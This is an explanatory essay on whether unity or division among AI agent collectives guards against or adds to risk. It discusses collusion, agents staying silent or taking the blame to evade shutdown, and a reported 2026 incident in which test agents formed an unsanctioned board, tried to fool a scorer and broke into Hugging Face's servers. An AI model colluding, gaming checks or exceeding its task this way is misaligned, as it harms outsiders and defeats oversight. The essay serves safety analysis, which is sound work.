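# Whether internal disunity in AI collectives guards against risk or adds to it

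## What does it mean for an AI collective to be united or divided?

An AI collective is a group of AI agents that interact closely enough for an observer to describe their behaviour as a whole. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders among the tasks such groups already do, and by 2026 companies were using teams of agents to write whole programs. A collective is united when its members pursue the same goals and act together with little conflict. It is divided when their goals differ, or when they share goals but fail to act together.

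There are two opposed arguments about how a collective's unity affects people outside it. One is that a united collective is dangerous because, if it has a bad goal, it will pursue that goal coherently and no member will stop it. The other is that divided agents are dangerous because they get in each other's way, work against each other and cause harm that no one is held responsible for. But "disunity" covers several quite different arrangements, and some might protect outsiders while others only cause accidents.

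### Agents and what joins them

An agent is a running copy of an AI model, set up with a role, instructions and tools. The model is a trained neural network, and copying it costs very little compared with training it, so one model can run as thousands of agents at the same time. One agent may have access to an inbox and instructions to read invoices, while another on the same model has access to a bank account and instructions to pay those invoices. Each agent works from its own context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at one time, and what one agent reads doesn't reach another unless something passes it on.

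Agents pass tasks and messages to each other through fairly ordinary software. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of the company's programming tool, describes the usual parts. A lead agent splits up the job, starts the other agents and combines their results. Agents claim tasks from a shared list, and a file lock prevents two of them from claiming the same one. A task that depends on another cannot be claimed until the other is complete. Each agent also has a mailbox, which is a file where the others write messages.

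Agents can also coordinate largely through shared files. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents worked on a shared codebase without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that could build the Linux kernel.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out that parallel agents need such links to avoid obstructing each other, and that they perform better when they share what they have learned. Designers now often fix each agent's role by hand. Epoch AI expects this practice to fade as developers train models to start and coordinate copies of themselves as needed, which would leave the models to decide how to divide the roles.

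A collective can also form without anyone designing it. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them set up or joined an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes the more general worry that several simpler systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose capabilities and goals differ from those of every member.

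Suppose a company hands its supplier payments to ten agents. A coordinator assigns the work. Three intake agents read invoices and enter them in the ledger, and a records agent keeps the suppliers' bank details. Two matching agents compare each invoice with the order and the delivery note. An approver decides whether to pay, and a payer holds the access to the bank account and sends the money. An auditor compares the ledger with the bank statements and reports to the human finance director, who wants the team to pay correct invoices on time and pay nothing else. Outsiders with something to lose include the suppliers, the company's owners and the staff paid from the same account.

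### Cooperation and conflict as separate measures

Biologists have a similar problem deciding when a group of living things counts as an organism. A honeybee colony consists of thousands of separate animals, yet in many ways it functions as one. In *Beyond society* (2009), the evolutionary biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann defined organisms by high cooperation and low conflict among their parts. They concluded that many of the usual criteria, including physical contiguity, close relatedness and membership in the same species, are not essential. They call the quality of being an organism "organismality" and treat it as a matter of degree.

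Strassmann treated cooperation and conflict as separate dimensions in *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), a Rice University press release: "the opposite of high cooperation is not conflict. It's absence of cooperation." A city needs enormous cooperation to keep running and is also full of conflict. A clone of aphids has almost no conflict, but the aphids do little for one another. High or low levels of each give four combinations, which Queller and Strassmann, in *What is an organism?*, label organisms, societies, simple groups and competitors.

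All four have counterparts among AI agents:

- High cooperation and low conflict (an organism). Carlini's compiler team comes close. Sixteen agents built one product, and nothing in the assignment gave any of them a reason to spoil another's work.
- High cooperation and high conflict (a society). A buyer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent might settle orders and delivery dates together every day while each presses the other on price. Hammond and colleagues expect such mixtures to be common, because agents that serve their users faithfully will inherit their users' differences.
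- Low cooperation and low conflict (a simple group). OpenAI's test agents were in this position before they found the message board, with thousands of them working on their own tasks and neither helping nor hindering the rest.
- Low cooperation and high conflict (competitors). Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which language models drew on a common resource, such as the fish in a lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. The runs that ended with an empty lake belong in this box.

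The measure is of actual conflict, meaning what the parts do to each other. Queller and Strassmann use relatedness and mutual dependence to help explain why a group has little conflict, not to measure how much it has. For AI, the nearest equivalent of relatedness is a shared model, which gives some reason to expect unity but falls well short of establishing it. Aphids in a clone are genetic copies of one another and still form only a simple group. Unrelated parts can also be united. In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, Queller and Strassmann (2016) count a cell and its mitochondria as one organism, although the two descend from different species. They don't consider interaction alone enough, either. The malaria parasite interacts with its human host in countless ways, most of them at the host's expense.

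Applying the scheme to software is reasonable because it defines an organism by how it functions and leaves the evolutionary explanation for later. It has two limits. The first is that a group's position can shift with circumstances, which is the main objection in *Contextual organismality* to assigning each group a single fixed point. OpenAI's agents went from a simple group to something near an organism within days, and the only change was that they could send messages. The second limit matters more for safety. Both measures concern relations among the members, so a group that scores high for organismality may still be dangerous to its neighbours, as a lion is.

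### Four things called disunity

Cooperation and conflict describe how a group behaves, but people who call a group divided are often describing how someone built it. They may mean any of four things. None of the four is the same as variety among the underlying models, so ten copies of one model aren't necessarily united, and ten different models aren't necessarily divided.

**Different goals.** Suppose the finance director instructs the payer to clear invoices quickly and the approver to conserve cash until the end of the quarter. The two now rank the same outcomes differently because of their instructions, even if both run on the same model. Agents running on different models can also share a goal. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran swarms in which expensive models planned the work and cheaper ones carried it out. Each swarm had a single goal, which the planners split into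 smaller pieces. Every mix of models produced work of similar quality, though the costs varied enormously.

A collective can be divided by **separated powers**. The approver cannot send money, the payer cannot approve an invoice, and neither can change a supplier's bank details. This division is deliberate, like the one constitutions make between courts and legislatures, and it is compatible with complete agreement about goals. The powers belong to the role, so the payer keeps the same bank access if the company moves it to a rival developer's model. Giving ten different models the same bank password does not separate their powers.

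Agents may also be less separate than their design suggests. In Anthropic's agent teams, a designer can restrict the tools available to each role, but an agent running inside the lead's own session keeps its messaging tool even when the designer's list forbids it. An agent can also be required to submit a plan to the lead before it starts work, but the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it, so only one agent has judged the plan. The agent's later edits and commands still go through the normal permission prompts.

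Agents in a collective can be divided by what they know. In a group that processes invoices, for example, the auditor may see the bank statements but not the messages between approver and payer, while the payer knows only the amount and account number from an invoice that the intake agent has read in full. Hammond and colleagues use the term "information asymmetry" for cases where interacting agents have different levels of information relevant to a joint action. It can arise because agents are limited in how much they can communicate, or because one of them withholds something. Even two copies of the same model have unequal information once they have read different documents. Some of this asymmetry is useful, because an auditor that never saw the approver's reasons for a payment cannot adopt them uncritically.

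**Poor coordination despite a shared goal.** Two intake agents enter the same invoice under different reference numbers, and the payer pays it twice, even though every agent was working toward correct payments. Hammond and colleagues showed that incompatible habits can cause this type of failure, using two driving agents with the same aim, both adapted from GPT-3.5. They trained one to yield to the right for emergency vehicles, following US rules, and the other to yield to the left, following Indian rules. These pairs failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for pairs without the special training.

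Variety among models is a matter of degree. In a comment on Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Donald Hobson listed degrees of similarity, from exact copies, through agents with the same network but no common memory, to networks with different architectures. A company that uses less similar models mainly gains some protection against correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake because they share a model, training or context. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many of the world's agents, and they list diversification among the possible remedies. In the payments team, if one model runs all ten agents and tends to miss a certain style of forged invoice, the matching agents, the approver and the auditor may each pass the forgery despite the separation of powers between them.

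So variety can make a division more valuable, but it is not itself a division. Variety also doesn't always keep agents from acting together. The agents on OpenAI's message board ran on more than one model, and Wijk and colleagues found some conflicts among them, but about 700 still joined a common attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

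Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' objectives match.

Miscoordination is a failure to act together despite a mutual and clear objective, as when the team paid the invoice twice. Agents have a mutual objective only if their preferences over outcomes are identical. Members of a relay team share an objective in this sense because they win or lose together, but two runners who both want the gold medal do not.

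Conflict arises between agents whose objectives partly agree and partly differ. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome in such a setting that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits and the emptied lake. Its core is the more familiar case of members with incompatible goals working against one another. Suppose the payer, told to be quick, marks every invoice urgent, and the approver, told to save cash, ignores the label. The company then pays urgent bills late and incurs penalties, so both agents do worse by their own instructions than they would have under a simple compromise.

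Collusion is cooperation that people did not want. The classic cases come from markets. After petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers, which Hammond and colleagues read as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude at drivers' expense. Their definition of collusion also covers agents that have no competing interests and are "jointly misaligned". Suppose a finance director assigns payments to one agent and auditing to another, so that the auditor will catch the payer's errors. If the auditor begins to leave those errors out of its reports to keep the team's record clean, the two are colluding, even though neither gains at the other's expense.

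Miscoordination and conflict are failures to cooperate, whereas collusion is successful cooperation that someone had reason to prevent. Better cooperation is therefore an awkward goal for a designer. If an AI that audits payments works more smoothly with the AI that makes them, there will be fewer duplicate payments, but the auditor may also report fewer of the payer's faults.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse as models become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' goals. If that is right, an argument against disunity based on poor coordination will soon be outdated, unlike one based on conflicting goals.

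### The two arguments

The argument that unity is the danger has four premises:

1. A collective can come to have a misaligned goal, an aim that the people responsible for it did not intend and would reject.
2. A united collective pursues its goal more effectively than a divided one, whatever the goal is.
3. When every member pursues the same misaligned goal, no member has a reason to stop the others.
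4. In a divided collective, some member will be both willing and able to stop, correct or report the others before they do serious harm. *The argument depends on this premise.*

Suppose the payments team's goal drifts from paying invoices on time to reducing the number that the ledger shows as late. The coordinator proposes moving the due dates, an intake agent edits the ledger, and the auditor, which shares the new goal, reports a good month. The problem gets worse as the team becomes more effective. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats copies of a single base agent as the extreme case of coordination around a goal, and suggests that a coordinated collective's intelligence may grow with the number of agents and the density of their interactions.

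None of that shows that division would help. AI Safety Book's *Intrasystem Conflict Causes* notes that goal conflict may stop a system from behaving as a unified agent, but a less unified system can still cause harm. For example, a payer and an approver that disagree about cash flow may both find altered due dates convenient. For division to prevent harm, some member must object to the particular act and have the power to do something about it, which amounts to an internal check.

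The argument that disunity is the danger also has four:

1. Members with different goals, information or powers miscoordinate more often and come into conflict more often.
2. Outsiders bear part of the cost, as when a supplier goes unpaid because two agents are at odds.
3. When harm results from many agents' separate steps, people have trouble finding out which agent, or which person behind it, should answer for it.
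4. A united collective would have a goal that people accept, or would let people correct it if the goal turned out to be wrong. *The argument depends on this premise.*

The first three premises are easier to believe than the rest, and Hammond and colleagues include the diffusion of accountability among the ethical problems of multi-agent systems. But on their own, these premises show only that division has drawbacks. The finance director would be right to accept those drawbacks if the alternative were ten agents that worked together smoothly to falsify the ledger and resisted being told to stop. To prefer unity, the director needs some assurance about the goal the agents would share, or about who could change it.

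The two marked premises could both be true. A company might then be able to build either a divided team with a working internal check or a united team that accepts correction, and could choose between them on cost. Both premises could also be false. In that case, the members of a divided team would quarrel over cash flow but never object to the altered dates, a united team would keep altering them against the director's orders, and the suppliers would have no protection either way.

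## Why might a united collective be more dangerous than a divided one?

One argument against unity is that agents with a shared goal can pool their access and divide the work. Suppose all ten agents on the payments team have drifted towards making the ledger show few late invoices. An intake agent that edits due dates and a records agent that edits supplier files could each do little alone, but together they can change a due date and the contract term that would expose the change. One agent can also alter entries while another writes replies to placate suppliers who complain.

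A shared goal also makes each agent more willing to be shut down. If the finance director becomes suspicious, one intake agent can take the blame for a typing error and let the director shut it down. It loses nothing it values as long as the other nine carry on. All ten also have a reason to keep quiet, since a report from any of them would set back their shared goal. The team can therefore work as effectively toward a bad goal as toward a good one.

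Human groups are rarely completely united. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators depend on other people to fight, administer and work for them, which spreads power through a society. Soldiers can refuse orders and clerks can leak documents. If AI systems loyal to the dictator replaced them, the dictator would no longer need anyone who might refuse.

Ngo expects a collective of AIs to be less goal-directed than a single AI of equal intelligence, because its members may work toward different goals. Extreme goal-directedness is an important part of the main argument that advanced AI is dangerous, so Ngo thinks that reducing it should reduce the risk, other things being equal. Wei Dai disagreed in a comment on Ngo's post, arguing that most designs for advanced AI are probably unsafe for one reason or another, so being less goal-directed doesn't by itself make a design safer.

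Ngo's own comparison with chimpanzees partly supports the doubt. No single human was clever enough to take over the world, but millions of humans learning from one another were, and they did it while competing. Ngo notes that competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. So the argument from coherent pursuit is best read as comparing a united collective with a divided one of equal ability, and it doesn't imply that the divided one is safe.

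### The arithmetic of the lone dissenter

Large conspiracies are usually fragile because one member who talks can end them. Suppose each of *n* agents notices some wrongdoing and independently reports it to a human with probability *q*. The chance that nobody reports is

(1 − q)^n

If each agent has a 1% chance of reporting (*q* = 0.01), the chance that 500 agents all stay silent is about 0.7%. Even a very weak tendency to report makes a large group hard to corrupt, as long as the agents decide independently.

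Now suppose there is a probability *c* that all the agents share one disposition, so that either all of them report or none does. The chance of silence becomes

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)(1 − q)^n

For *c* = 0.5 and the same 500 agents, this is about 50%.

| Number of agents | Chance of silence if agents decide independently | Chance of silence if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 68% |
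| 500 | 0.7% | 49.8% |
| 5,000 | practically zero | 49.5% |

Adding agents shrinks the second term of the formula but leaves the first, c(1 − q), unchanged. In a group of 500, the expected number of reports is five with or without a shared disposition. With a shared disposition, however, all 500 reports arrive together on one occasion in a hundred, and none arrive on the other 99.

Small teams gain little from independence at this rate. In the ten-agent payments team, independent agents with *q* = 0.01 would all stay silent nine times in ten, so the finance director would do better to raise *q* than to add members. Independence can also produce too many false alarms. If each of 500 agents independently raises a false alarm on 1% of honest jobs, the director receives at least one on more than 99% of those jobs and may stop reading the alarms.

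### Why copies may share a disposition

Two copies of one model have the same network, so they start with the same inclinations about what counts as wrongdoing and whether to report it. They differ only in what each has read and in the randomness with which a model picks its words. If an inclination is strong, that randomness changes the wording of an answer but not the decision.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model contradicts itself. The researchers asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. One question was what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

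That is good evidence that the copies share strong inclinations, but it doesn't show whether one copy might occasionally dissent. If each copy independently dissented one time in a hundred, 20 answers would contain no dissent 82% of the time. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that 20 samples can't rule out rare variation. Their models also answered single questions, without the different roles and documents that agents in a working team have. When the researchers asked 20 further questions with varied framings, such as a promised tip or a threat, every model kept to one position on at least 17, but a promised tip changes an agent's context much less than a week of different work would.

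The same test gives some reason to doubt that copies would share a *misaligned* goal. Graham and colleagues also tested models that researchers had deliberately made misbehave by training them on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. These models contradicted themselves far more. When asked about goals its developers hadn't intended, the insecure-code model spoke of seeking maximum power in one answer and of making the world a better place in another. Ten copies of such a model might not be able to sustain a conspiracy. But the crude training method may have caused the incoherence. When Graham and colleagues trained models to give politically slanted answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency, so a goal acquired during full-scale training could be much more stable.

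Using different models only partly prevents shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they shared a developer or architecture, or if both were more accurate. If the link with accuracy holds, models' errors will become less independent as the models improve.

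In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The vote often overruled a correct dissenter, and somebody outside the group would have had to check the minority answers for that dissent to be useful. These are mistakes about facts rather than unwillingness to report a colleague, but they still bear on the argument because an agent has to recognise a forged invoice before it can object to one.

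### Are complex systems too conflicted to pursue one goal?

One objection is that any sufficiently complex system, whether a person, a society or an advanced AI, has too much internal conflict to pursue a single goal. If so, a large AI collective could never be united enough to carry out a bad plan, and there would be no need to worry about the dangers of unity.

A collective's internal conflicts are real, but they don't show that it is safe. People and organisations largely act as if they had unified goals, even though they often act against those goals too. A company whose departments fight over the budget still makes and sells its product. To be dangerous, a collective needs only enough unity to carry out the harm, which may be much less than perfect unity.

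Human disunity also has causes that an AI might lack. People learn to suppress traits that others punish but still wish to express them, which leaves them conflicted. An AI trained toward one objective might have little of this conflict, while one trained to satisfy many people with incompatible expectations might have a good deal. Some internal failures would be hard for any system to fix, as when the part that decides priorities gets stuck on a useless project and no other part can overrule it. The first very capable systems may well fail in such ways. There is less reason to expect that every later system will, since many developers will be trying to prevent this.

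### The hot mess view

A more careful version of the objection concerns what AI failures will usually look like. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. The evidence was a small survey of colleagues who had all done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most commonly, both. One group ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by how well a single consistent goal explained their behaviour. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. However, the raters disagreed a good deal about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the results suggestive.

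A less coherent entity can still be more effective than a more coherent one. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly an entity's total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An organisation with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that loses 70% to internal disorder still has 30.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey with measurements. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

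error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. (For multiple-choice questions, the average is a normalised geometric mean of the answer probabilities, and the distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution departs from another.) Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

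Suppose someone asks a matching agent 30 times which of three bank accounts belongs to a supplier. If it names the same wrong account every time, the error is all bias, as one would expect from an agent that was trying to send the money there. If its answers are spread across all three accounts, most of the error is variance, and the agent looks confused.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier, on tasks that included multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Even on the same question, the longer half of a model's attempts was less consistent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate.

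Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

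Critics have disputed both the measure and the conclusion. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it scores as extremely incoherent even though it rarely fails at what it is trying to do. A reply on behalf of the research team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for something closer to consistency of errors across samples, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

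Graham and colleagues found a related fault in the multiple-choice results. On those tests, error-incoherence is approximately

(1 − share of answers that are the model's most common one) ÷ (1 − share that are correct)

A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125. The score tends to rise as models get better, even if they change their answers less often. When Graham and colleagues applied four other measures of inconsistency to the same data, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families. This leaves little support for the idea that language models become messier as they get larger.

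The finding about long reasoning has held up better, although *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a rival explanation. Perhaps a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answers to a question than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

Hägele and colleagues used tasks with well-defined correct answers, and they believe the training objectives behind them were sound. They worry that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve. This limit on their findings matters even more for the payments team, because a team that learns to reduce the number of late invoices in the ledger, after somebody rewarded it for that number, has been trained on a badly chosen objective.

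### What carries over from one model to a group

All of these measurements concern single models, and a group can be more consistent than its members. Hägele and colleagues showed this by averaging o4-mini's answers to the same question in batches of up to 32. Averaging made the answers more consistent, with variance falling in proportion to batch size, but it left their bias, or systematic error, unchanged.

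*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested a system of AI agents on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs one at a time. An agent that errs on 1% of steps will, on average, fail within about 100 steps. The system broke the puzzle into minimal steps, had several agents solve each one independently, took a vote, and used a filter to reduce correlated errors. It completed more than a million steps without a mistake.

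Voting greatly reduces errors when agents err independently. If three agents each err on 1% of steps, at least two will err on the same step about 0.03% of the time. With five agents, a majority will err about 0.001% of the time. So even if single agents are incoherent over long tasks, a collective that checks each step by vote may not be. Sohl-Dickstein suggested something similar about human organisations, whose internal rules might direct many people towards a more coherent goal than any of them would manage alone.

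A majority vote filters out dissent along with error. Suppose that on any given step, 99% of the agents go along with a misaligned goal and 1% object. A majority vote among five agents overrides the objection almost every time, just as it removes slips in the puzzle. The collective then pursues the bad goal more consistently than its average member does. A designer who wants both reliable work and an internal check therefore can't rely on voting for both, and needs some way for a lone objection to reach a human.

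Voting also has limits, because several agents must attempt the same step before anyone acts on it. Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical in the real world, where actions can't be undone. When agents divide a job without repeating one another's work, their errors add up, and the group would be less coherent than its individual members. For example, a chain of 100 steps with a 1% error rate at each contains at least one error 63% of the time.

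### Committees whose members hold vetoes

Voting makes a group more consistent when its members already lean the same way. Members with different goals might seem much harder to unify if each holds a veto. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* takes this position, using the example of a committee that must agree unanimously to change its pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it already has. Nobody can exploit the committee by leading it through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off. Yet it has no utility function, meaning that no single numerical score for each pizza would predict its choices.

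Four years later, Wentworth took the opposite view. *Why Not Subagents?*, written with a co-author, argues that such a committee has a reason to turn itself into a single agent. In its example, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They get random offers to swap their pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes block the route from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

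So they sign a contract before the offers begin. John promises that, with some probability, he won't veto the move from mushroom to anchovy, and David makes a similar promise about the move from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the two probabilities so that they expect to end up with anchovy just as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both. As long as the committee's preferences contain such a gap, another contract can make its members better off. Once no gaps remain, a utility function describes the committee's choices, and the committee behaves like one agent from the outside.

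The approver and the payer in the payments team might likewise replace their vetoes with a common policy. Under a contract like John and David's, an approver that dislikes forged invoices wouldn't see more of them on average, but it would have promised in advance to let some through, and it wouldn't block them when the promise applied. The suppliers take no part in the bargaining, and the argument doesn't show that they gain when the agents do. The result also raises a difficulty for Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences, like the committee's, to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

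The argument shows that agents have an incentive to unify, but several things can prevent them from acting on it. They need binding promises, and they may fail to agree on how to share the gains. If they disagree about which offers are coming, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although bets or insurance between them might solve this. Agents that care only about the current offer have no reason to sign a contract about later ones, unless a designer or a training process completes their preferences. Because the value of an option can change with time and new information, a workable contract would have to be a whole policy for responding to events.

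Financial markets test how much these obstacles matter. Traders can write enforceable contracts and have plenty of money at stake, yet most economists hold that no single utility function describes most real markets. *Why Not Subagents?* treats this as a puzzle, since anyone who could arrange the missing contracts should be able to charge for the service. Either the gains are too small to justify the bargaining, or people haven't yet worked out how to collect them. AI agents might bargain with far less effort than traders do, and copies that have read the same documents would have fewer differences of belief to overcome.

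## What did the agent swarms of 2026 show about unity?

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents belonging to OpenAI formed a working collective within days, without contracts and without anyone asking them to. Among other things, they worked together to break into the servers of the hosting company Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the episode from the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Two of the three investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In its incident report, OpenAI calls the episode the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorisation.

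### How separate agents became a collective

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that gives each agent a program with a specified weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of text, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness couldn't yield the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. OpenAI found that these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

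On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed others using the same internal software service and left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May, and OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July when it replaced the service. The new agents couldn't read the old messages, but most of them ran on a research model that had trained while such boards were in use.

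The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they tried to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and they could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Hundreds of agents made the same mistake and spent days on it, which is a correlated failure on a large scale.

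The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's analysis pointed to a search for answers as the motive, while Wijk and colleagues found that most agents wanted clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. After the first successful intrusion the next morning, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. The 90% figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. Over the whole period, about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part. They gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

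### What held the group together

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

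Still, the group might have survived without the coordinator. Most assignments came from other agents, and different agents led the attack on Hugging Face. The coordinator sent some assignments related to the attack, to look for a link to its own project, and seemed to lose interest when the agents it had sent found none.

Most agents seem to have joined because they already wanted the same thing. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, allowing several motives for each:

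| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, orders and loyalty mattered less than a shared predicament.

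Some agents went further than common interest required. Several of the group's experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them, and only other agents could use the results. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds", and the first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in.

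The agents often judged that they had little to lose from these sacrifices. An agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early only after deciding that its own chances were probably near zero. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew from its own attempt because it thought the risk to its task was too high. Even so, Wijk and colleagues saw no free-riding, in which agents use the group's discoveries and contribute nothing.

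Agents also came to treat the board as an authority. One reasoned that it was free to explore some cloud credentials because nobody on the board had put a hold on them. Another, considering a risky experiment, wrote, "We should obey collective." OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool and believes the habit carried over to improvised channels. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that reading the board may have led agents to increasingly identify as members of a swarm, though this is a conjecture based on a few snippets of reasoning.

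Agents also took the example of others as a reason to continue. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that the swarm worsened its members' individual failings in this way. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced the incident's main steps, similarly found that some of the individual behaviours were not egregious but their combination was. An agent that asks others for help has done little harm by itself, but the danger increases when another agent answers with a working method of attack and a third uses it.

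Acting together extended what the agents could do. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For instance, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so only agents still running can learn how the scorer treated that answer. But the group didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and the investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination was a distraction.

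Other evidence is also mixed. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent ones using the same amount of computation. Anderson argues that real attacks may gain more from coordination because many agents can act before the defenders respond. The swarm also kept to the modest goal of passing its test, which is some evidence against the idea that such groups quickly develop more ambitious goals.

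### Refusals, doubts and a veto

Some agents dissented. One saw that another had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, recognised this as an attack and decided to stay out of it. *Deviant Machines* quotes what appears to be a separate refusal from OpenAI's records, in which an agent calls the intrusion "clearly unethical" and adds, "We won't". A third agent held a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It avoided doing either, but kept using stolen credentials to explore.

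The clearest success for an internal objection began when an agent that had gained access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It was unsure whether this was proper, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the message as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed.

The vetoing agent appears to have been the same one that found the Hugging Face credentials and carried out the first intrusion. It objected to deceiving a person but evidently not to breaking into a company's servers. The veto also worked because the agent with the idea asked before acting and was willing to accept a refusal. The veto stopped one email to a dataset owner, but the attack continued.

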